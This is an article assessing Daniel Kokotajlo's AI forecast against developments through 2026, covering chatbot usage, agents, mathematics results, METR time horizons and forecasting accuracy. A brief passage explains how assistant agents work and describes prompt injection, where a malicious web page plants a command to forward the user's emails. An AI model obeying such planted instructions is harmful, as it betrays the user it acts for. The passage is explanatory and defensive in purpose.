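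Progress sped up at both companies, but a factor of seven describes OpenAI's recovery better than it describes the industry. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this, and Anthropic's faster progress in the same year makes it less likely. A change in the training data could also explain part of the fall in loss. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the things companies adjust. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on its own code would have fallen faster than the loss on ordinary text.

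### Had progress moved away from pretraining?

Kokotajlo's prediction that bigger models would no longer be "cool" in 2025 was right about fashion, and remained so in 2026. Raschka writes that pretraining kept improving but was "boring", while most of the attention went to reinforcement learning and the software that lets models act as agents.

Kokotajlo's line was right about where progress came from for about a year, while OpenAI's reasoning models improved with almost no change in loss. From early 2026, pretraining again contributed a great deal. Kokotajlo wrote about model size and didn't claim that pretraining was finished. In his forecast for 2026, companies go back to training bigger models for longer.

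The role of size in the gains of 2026 is less clear. Mythos was probably larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and OpenAI had far more chips than before. But most Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov guesses that new methods that became available during the year were equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute. For Anthropic at least, better pretraining seems to have come as much from methods as from scale.

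The faster fall in loss also improved overall ability less than one might expect. In 2024, when Epoch AI's capability index began to rise faster, OpenAI's loss hardly changed. According to Epoch AI, the length of the tasks that models can complete also began to grow 40% faster that October. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching change in trend, as Techkoll reports. Both indices may be too coarse to show the effect, or the benefits may take time to appear, since companies have to adapt their later training to each new base model. Reinforcement learning may also have been yielding less than in 2025, with pretraining making up the difference.

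## 2026: AI assistants and how many people use them

In the forecast, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" by 2026. Assistants that run errands and chatbots that people talk to for fun have merged into one product, which hundreds of millions of people use regularly. They mostly use it for help, such as deciding whether to wear shorts that day, ordering toothpaste and an air purifier, or checking whether a cover letter sounds professional. Most also have a few open-ended conversations for fun, and many start treating their chatbot as a friend.

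Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would use chatbots but was right about most of what they would want from them. The exception was ordering toothpaste, which chatbots could do by late 2026, though probably only a small minority of users let one do their shopping.

### ChatGPT's users in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in February 2025, four times as many as in November 2023. The later figures in the table are from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) and *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026).

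| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | |
| July 2025 | 700 million | About 60 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | About 40 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | About 20 million |
| End of July 2026 | 1 billion | About 20 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | About 100 million |

OpenAI had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, as Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. It was seven months late, which 문 blames on competition from Google and Anthropic. The billion it announced on 31 July included users of its other products, such as the coding tool Codex. ChatGPT alone passed a billion in August, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

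From October 2025 to July 2026, ChatGPT grew about a third as fast as in early 2025. Kokotajlo had forecast such a slowdown for 2024 because he expected chatbots to have gained most of the users they would ever get by then. That explanation doesn't fit the later slowdown, because ChatGPT's rivals were growing quickly and ChatGPT then gained 200 million users in two months.

It is unclear whether the fast growth lasted. On 2 November, Adam Fry of OpenAI said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days, according to IT之家. But OpenAI had already reported 1.2 billion on 29 September, and it was still saying "over 1.2 billion" in early December. Growth at Fry's rate from 29 September would have brought the number to about 1.4 billion by then. Either growth had slowed sharply again, or the September figure included people who used only OpenAI's other products. OpenAI's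 wording in September, "our collective 1.2B weekly users", allows for the second explanation.

Far more people were also paying for ChatGPT. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives over 100 million paying users in December 2026, compared with 50 million individual subscribers in February. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that only the December figure includes business accounts. DoNews also reports 9 million paying business users in February. Including them gives a fairer comparison, with a rise of about 70% from 59 million. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* puts the share of weekly users who pay at about 5% in April 2025, and by December 2026 it was about 8%.

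### Are there "already billions" of users?

Kokotajlo told Collier in early 2026 that his "hundreds of millions" had been too low, because the number was "already billions". Companies' published figures seem to support him. The table combines those that The News in Data collected with Alibaba's and the research firm QuestMobile's figures for three Chinese chatbots.

| Chatbot | Users | Counted per | Date | Who counted |
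|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Week | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini | 1 billion | Month | About August 2026 | Google |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | 245 million | Month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 172 million | Month | September 2025 | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek | 145 million | Month | September 2025 | QuestMobile |
| Grok | 117 million | Month | March 2026 | SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer xAI |
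| Qwen (Alibaba) | 100 million | Month | January 2026 | Alibaba |

These figures add up to almost 4 billion, but the total isn't a count of distinct people, because anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini appears twice, and somebody with two ChatGPT accounts may too. Monthly counts also include occasional users whom weekly counts miss, and the figures' dates are more than a year apart. Meta AI and Gemini are built into products that billions of people already had, such as WhatsApp and Android phones, so some of their users may have tried them only once, out of curiosity.

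Companies' own counts can also be too high. Sensor Tower, which applies the same method to every app, estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, while Google claimed 900 million. Surveys avoid double counting because they count people instead of accounts, but they usually cover one country. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults three times in March and April 2026, and in the last survey 4.3% had used Claude in the past week, equivalent to about 11 million people.

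We can roughly test "billions" by adding only groups of users that hardly overlap. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where 602 million people had used generative AI by December 2025, according to the government's China Internet Network Information Center. Adding ChatGPT's 900 million users in February 2026 gives about 1.5 billion. Kokotajlo was right at the time only if another 500 million people used Gemini, Meta AI or some other chatbot but not ChatGPT, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

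By December 2026 the same sum gives 1.8 billion, even without any growth in China. If a third of the Gemini users that Sensor Tower counted in May didn't use ChatGPT, the total would pass 2 billion. "Billions" was probably premature when he said it but probably true by the end of the year, if someone who uses a chatbot once a month counts as a user. The forecast's "hundreds of millions" was too low, since ChatGPT alone had passed a billion weekly users.

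### What people ask for

The best evidence on what people want from ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming drew 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Software removed personal information, and then language models sorted the messages into categories so no human had to read them, as UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* explains. The classifier also received up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "make it shorter" means little alone. The researchers compared its classifications with people's on a set of public conversations.

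Practical guidance made up 28.3% of the messages, writing 28.1% and requests for information 21.3%. Kokotajlo's question about shorts belongs under either practical guidance or requests for information, and his cover letter belongs under writing. The cover letter example also matches the most common kind of writing request, since about two-thirds of them asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate a text the user had supplied rather than write a new one. His examples did not include teaching or tutoring, which about a tenth of all messages asked for.

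OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026. Practical advice was still the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while writing had fallen from 34% in July 2024 to 21% (Rijo 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). About one in five messages was a request for information. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that this share had risen less than OpenAI's earlier data suggested, so small differences between the two data sets probably mean little.

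The share of ChatGPT requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). The number of work requests could still have grown a lot, because total messages per day grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025 alone. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out company accounts and Codex, so when an employer bought ChatGPT, its employees' work questions would have dropped out of the sample.

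Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which doesn't rely on OpenAI's sample, covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 American adults between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten, ahead of work and making images. The result for work differs from OpenAI's mostly because the two studies define it differently. The Rutgers team gave each conversation one main subject, so a nurse's question about a drug could count as health in one study and work in the other. The participants may not be typical, since they volunteered to share their conversations and people with something to hide presumably didn't.

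Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes a tool that Epoch AI built from the metadata of 8.3 million ChatGPT messages (such as when each was sent) and reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of people who had joined since October 2025. After six months, they were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Only people who joined in the study's first weeks had been users for six months when it ended, but the result fits Kokotajlo's word "regularly".

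### How many people treat a chatbot as a friend?

Companionship is a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. In the 2025 study, relationships, personal reflection, games and role play together made up 2.3% of messages, and greetings and small talk another 2%. Anthropic examined conversations with Claude in 2025 and found that about 2.9% involved emotional support or personal advice, and less than 0.5% were companionship or role play.

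Users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so even 2.3% is about 410 million messages a week. A share of messages also can't show how many people sent them. If everyone had one personal conversation a month and asked for help with spreadsheets the rest of the time, companionship would be a negligible share of messages, but Kokotajlo would still be right that most people have a few such conversations.

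The study also excluded users under 18 and other companies' apps, where companionship may be most common. In a 2025 survey of about a thousand American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, romance or practising conversation. Kokotajlo's "many people" seems fair, and so does his claim that most use is for help.

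The predicted merger of assistants and entertainment chatbots has come mainly from assistants adding entertainment features. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to Grok, including a flirtatious anime character, which is very close to the forecast's "entertainment-chatbot modules". ChatGPT can joke, remember details of its users' lives and talk aloud, and OpenAI made its newest assistants look like fuzzy cartoon characters. Entertainment chatbots have moved much less toward becoming assistants. Character.AI and Replika still mainly sell conversation, and their users generally don't expect the characters to do tasks such as shopping.

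### How an assistant acts

A language model can only produce tokens. To turn it into an assistant, a developer puts it inside a program that carries out some of what it writes. The combination is usually called an agent, and it works in a loop:

1. The program gives the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a browser, a calendar, a folder of files or a way to run code. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and what input it needs.
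2. The model writes either a reply to the user or a command in a fixed format, for example to open a certain web page.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. For a web page, this may be the text, or a screenshot that the program converts into image tokens. The model can then write a command to click on a particular spot.
4. The model reads everything so far and writes the next command. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer, asks the user for permission or reaches a limit.

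An assistant that works while its user is asleep needs only a timer to restart the loop. When the input gets too long, the model can save a summary to a file, much like the "notes to self" in the forecast, and continue from that.

This takes a lot of computation because the input grows with every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 tokens in the first step, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the last, or 2.55 million in all. Developers can store and reuse much of the earlier computation, but a long errand still requires far more than a normal answer.

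Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would finish a 50-step errand about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95% of the time. Real agents do better when they notice and correct their mistakes. They also face a danger that ordinary chatbots mostly don't, because web pages enter the model's input alongside the user's instructions. A malicious page can include a command to forward the user's emails, for example. This is one reason to make the assistant ask the user before spending money.

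### Shopping, office work and coding

OpenAI introduced an always-on assistant called Dots in September 2026. It can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Forlini names Meta's Muse and a product from the startup Instinct as rivals. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

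*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. A Dot can therefore buy the toothpaste and the air purifier, but the user still has to confirm the order. Buying toothpaste was not a very demanding example, since Amazon's Alexa could reorder household goods by voice years before 2021. Watching for a price drop and then arguing for a refund is much harder.

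OpenAI built a test called *LifeVal* to measure how well its models handle everyday errands. The company first asked 3,995 people what they would most like an AI assistant to help with, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*. The resulting 169 tasks include finding and enrolling a child in a nursery, buying groceries within a budget and sorting out government forms. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, GPT-5.6 scored 80.0% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%, according to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum.

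Most of the improvement therefore came in about seven months, and there was almost none afterwards. The scores are average marks, so a model that scored 80% may have done most of every task rather than finished four out of five. OpenAI hasn't published the full list of tasks or the marking scheme, and outsiders can't repeat the test or run other companies' models on it. An assistant that scores 80% would be very useful for finding flats to rent, where the user checks the results anyway, but its mistakes would be a concern if it were paying bills.

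OpenAI tests office work separately with GDPval, in which experts compare a model's documents, spreadsheets and presentations with those of experienced professionals from 44 occupations. In December 2025 the experts judged GPT-5.2's work to be as good or better about 71% of the time. But each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas much of an office job is working out what the boss wants and finding the right files.

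Coding agents have the advantage of being able to run a program and see whether it works. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models for users. These are specialised jobs at a leading AI company, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how agents do with an ordinary website, but the results show that reliability still varies widely within one field. OpenAI evidently finds the agents useful anyway, since some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on them.

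### How many people let an assistant act for them?

Searching the web is the simplest use of a tool, and if it counts as acting, AI assistants already act very often. According to IT之家, Fry told Big Technology that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only questions that lead it to look something up online. Google said it handled about 14 billion searches a day in 2025, so a fifth would be almost 3 billion.

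Far fewer people can have used an assistant like Dots, because OpenAI at first offered it only to subscribers on the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. Sam Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI did this because Dots needs so much computing power, and that a small launch would show how people used it. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide, having found ways to cut the cost, partly by giving easier tasks to smaller models. Forlini reports that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on difficult everyday tasks.

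OpenAI hasn't published how many people use Dots. The number can't exceed its roughly 100 million paying users, about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users. It must be well below that, because many subscribers won't have tried a feature that reached them only days ago, and those on the cheap Go plan don't have it. Coding agents were more established, but at the start of the year they also had few users relative to ChatGPT. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users.

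Kokotajlo told Collier that he felt "pretty good" about his line on the age of the assistant. He was right about the year such assistants became a mass-market product, but most people who talked to a chatbot in 2026 still got only advice from it and ordered products themselves.

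## 2026: abilities beyond the forecast, and how other forecasters did

In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026, users want help with clothes, shopping and cover letters. Of the models' abilities, he described conversation, persuasion and games in the most detail and wrote little about programming or mathematics. In his story for 2025, researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, ask the models for new ideas and get mostly plausible nonsense. This was still partly true at the end of 2026, but the models' abilities in mathematics and programming far exceeded anything in the forecast.

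### From exam questions to open problems

High-school mathematics was still hard for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point and reports that few mathematicians had expected such results so soon. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so solving them did not show that the models could do mathematical research.

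Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of much harder problems that are meant for top experts and have answers a computer can check. The best score was 2% in late 2024 and 24% after OpenAI announced o3. It reached 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

By then models were also solving previously unsolved problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, which put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 papers of new results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from 1965 takes time proportional to n log n for n data points, and the new one raises the logarithm to a power just below 1. The difference is too small for engineers to notice. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson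 (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas behind them.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the days after the release. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised that OpenAI's model had used a trick of his, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics, in two problems that seemed to him unrelated. So at least some of the solutions came from applying human methods where no human had thought to try them.

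djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a conjecture. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

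### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out as numbers get larger. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x. For x = 10 billion, the true count is 455,052,511, and the estimate is too high by only 3,104. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the error always stays this small.

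Riemann linked the error to a function that begins as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum works only for some values of s, but a standard method extends the function to all complex numbers except s = 1. Each complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that every s at which ζ(s) is zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the error in the prime count stays below (√x × ln x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. For 10 billion that limit is about 91,600, so the actual error is well within it. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of these zeros without finding an exception, but no amount of checking could rule out one further along.

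Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note on his website, together with a formal proof of 17 million lines (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The formal proof is in Lean, a language in which every step is explicit enough for a small program to check. To trust the result, a mathematician only has to confirm that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms, without reading all 17 million lines.

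People will need much longer to understand why the hypothesis is true. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to another, about the equations of fluid flow, but formally validating it could take several years.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures ability by how long a task takes a person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve for the chance P of completing a task that takes a person time t:

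P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of 40 hours and completes 80% of six-hour tasks, β is about 0.73 and the model should complete about 94% of one-hour tasks. The model may need far less time than a person to do these tasks.

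METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest results, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed no slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year, and a horizon of about one working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two horizons are only roughly comparable.

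Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so their progress since then is more impressive than the doubling times alone suggest.

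Whether a model can complete a task depends at least as much on the type of task as on its length. In 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year models would succeed half the time on programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it predicted a task length closer to hours or days.

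Models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing tests of AI ability is part of safety research, so this is probably the closest anyone has come to testing Kokotajlo's scene with the alignment researchers. The result supports him, a year after the scene takes place. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

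Even so, AI is already speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post Kokotajlo co-wrote, called this "very unexpected" and brought its forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027. If models contribute this much while their ideas for tests are useless, the benefit presumably comes from writing code and running experiments, which Kokotajlo had mostly not described.

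Kokotajlo did not mean 2026 to mark the limit of what AI could do. In a comment under *What 2026 looks like*, he challenged readers to name any ability needed to speed up AI research that his story did not already contain in a weak form. He expected abilities like those of late 2026 to arrive later, and he did not expect them to become obvious first in mathematics.

### What Hendrycks predicted

In August 2021, Dan Hendrycks posted a list of predictions under the forecast, after spending half an hour on it. He knew the tests of AI ability well because he had led the work on MMLU and MATH, and several of his predictions are more specific than Kokotajlo's.

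| Hendrycks's prediction | His year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Research models use tools such as web browsers and terminals | 2022 | OpenAI's WebGPT was using a browser by December 2021 |
| Models can pass the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam | 2023 | GPT-4 passed the whole exam in March 2023 |
| Dense models have about 10 trillion parameters | 2023 | No company is known to have released one with even a trillion |
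| The best models get only about 40% on MATH | 2024 | Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and o1 95% in 2024 |
| Chatbots diagnose illnesses better than nearly all doctors | 2024 | GPT-4 outscored the typical doctor on written cases in a small trial |
| Models become great at using hacking tools | 2026 | The best score on a set of professional hacking exercises rose from 35% to 82% during 2025 |

Hendrycks was right about tools and the bar exam, and Kokotajlo had made no equally clear prediction about either. Hendrycks also correctly expected chatbots to replace some Google searches by 2025. Kokotajlo's forecast of half a trillion parameters was much better than Hendrycks's 10 trillion. Hendrycks's error may be smaller than it looks, because training a dense model of that size on as much text as GPT-3 would take 6 × 10 trillion × 300 billion, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the estimate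 for GPT-4. He did not state how much text he had in mind, so this may be a coincidence.

His MATH prediction was too low, even though he had helped create the test and assumed that developers would combine their models with search. Minerva beat his figure two years early, but only because Google had it attempt each problem many times and graded its most common answer. It scored 34% with one attempt per problem. An early version of GPT-4 passed 40% with one attempt in March 2023, which was also earlier than he had predicted.

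Professional forecasters did worse. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had worked on MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score on it. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Minerva's score of 50.3% came out on the last day of that month. So at least one person in 2021 predicted some abilities more accurately than Kokotajlo, but nobody in this comparison came close on mathematics.

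### How readers have graded the forecast

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, from February 2025, is the most systematic grading of the forecast. The grader picked 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and gave each 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness. The last column shows the points as a share of the maximum.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
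| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

The grader added up the results incorrectly, reporting 8 as partly right and 6 as wrong. The reported average correctness score of 1.43 is also higher than the 1.34 calculated from the table, perhaps because the grader changed some scores while grading.

Each claim also received a difficulty score, from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something no trend suggested. The grader calls the product of the two scores "smartness", a measure borrowed from an earlier study of famous futurists. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 out of 10, compared with 2.50 for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and the grader admits the comparison is unfair. Difficulty is also hard to judge afterwards, since a prediction that came true tends to look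 more obvious than it was.

Ten months after progress had begun to speed up, the grader found the forecast "under-optimistic on capabilities". Kokotajlo had at first been too optimistic. In a comment under the original post, he admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those the public could use. A reader of the 2025 evaluation later asked what he would now change in his predictions for 2025 and 2026. His reply, five months before the Olympiad results, mentioned putting less emphasis on video games but did not mention mathematics.

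Scott Alexander judges the forecast much more generously in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He writes of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", and then lists exceptions, such as the wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander gives no scores, and he had just written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorts the claims by subject and concludes that the technical ones held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. The 2025 grader had a similar impression, but Nardo relies partly on that evaluation and partly on Kokotajlo's own account to Collier, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Nardo's list of successes leaves out technical misses, such as the year-long training runs and the idea that games would produce capable agents. It also includes the largest training run of 2024, which was a success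 only if one dates models by release.

Nardo's pattern does appear in a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, predicted results for the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too cautious about the hacking exercises (62% forecast, 82% actual). They made their worst error on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

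Nardo explains the pattern by saying that a forecaster can extend a line on a graph of test scores, but no such graph exists for politics. This seems right, though the revenue error is a partial exception, because there was a graph of revenue to extend, but revenue then grew faster than before.

### Forecasters who underestimated the last 18 months

Forecasters with much more recent information than Kokotajlo had often underestimated AI's abilities too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions from 2025 with what happened in the following 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their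 "six months" as six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors were. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of his panel predicted. AI passed 32% within months and was close to 97% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right.

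Researchers' expectations about open problems were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought models that were good at problems with known answers might still lack new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

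Todd blames his errors mainly on assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it goes from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to go from 2% to 4%, although the gain in percentage points is five times as large.

"Almost everyone" is too strong, since the 421 survey participants predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. Todd also chose which forecasts to review. But his panelists gave numbers and ranges in advance, so readers can check how wrong they were, which is much harder with a forecast written as a story.

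### What grading a story leaves out

Kokotajlo didn't number his predictions, so each grader has to decide what counts as one. The 2025 grader also had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, extract claims. It found two valid ones that the grader had missed, including the prediction that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year. When the model scored the claims for 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale of only two. The model had no web access and little information about events after October 2023, so people would probably agree more closely. But many of the claims are so vague that two careful readers could disagree about them, as the earlier dispute over fading hype showed.

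The claims also depend on one another. Once ChatGPT succeeded, the predictions about hype, investment and revenue became much more likely to come true. So getting 19 of 35 claims right is weaker evidence of skill than getting 19 of 35 unrelated questions right would be.

Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for his claims, so they can't be graded with the Brier score, a common way to score forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who was 90% sure gets a penalty of 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while someone who said 50% gets 0.25 either way. Collier quotes Kokotajlo only as saying that reality stayed closer to his story than even he had expected. If he had thought each claim only 30% likely, getting more than half of them right would mean he had been underconfident. If he had thought each 80% likely, the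 same result would mean he had been overconfident.

Scoring predictions for correctness also misses omissions. A forecaster loses points for predicting that AI will not solve a famous open problem by 2026, but not for failing to mention mathematics at all. The forecast's largest error about AI's abilities, its omission of mathematics, therefore doesn't affect its score.

People also went back to this forecast because it had turned out well. Other participants in the vignettes project wrote stories about the future of AI too. Without comparable grades for those stories, it is hard to tell how much of Kokotajlo's success was skill and how much was luck, since one of several writers could have guessed well by chance.

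## Economic growth up to the end of 2026

In Kokotajlo's story for 2026, companies sell lucrative AI services, AI has automated some jobs and the stock market is "going crazy", but the world economy is growing no faster than before. Kokotajlo pointed out that the internet hadn't sped up growth either. For 2024, he had written that any effect on GDP was too small to detect.

He was right about growth in both years. By 2026, however, AI had begun to affect the US economy, mainly through companies' heavy spending on data centres and the large rise in their share prices. There is much less evidence that using AI makes people more productive.

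### How AI enters GDP

Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is what households consume, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Imports have a minus sign because the other terms include foreign goods, and GDP measures only what a country produces.

Spending on a data centre counts as investment. If an American company spends $100 million on servers from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $100 million and US GDP stays the same. NVIDIA is an American company, but factories in Asia make most of its chips, and much of the assembly also happens abroad.

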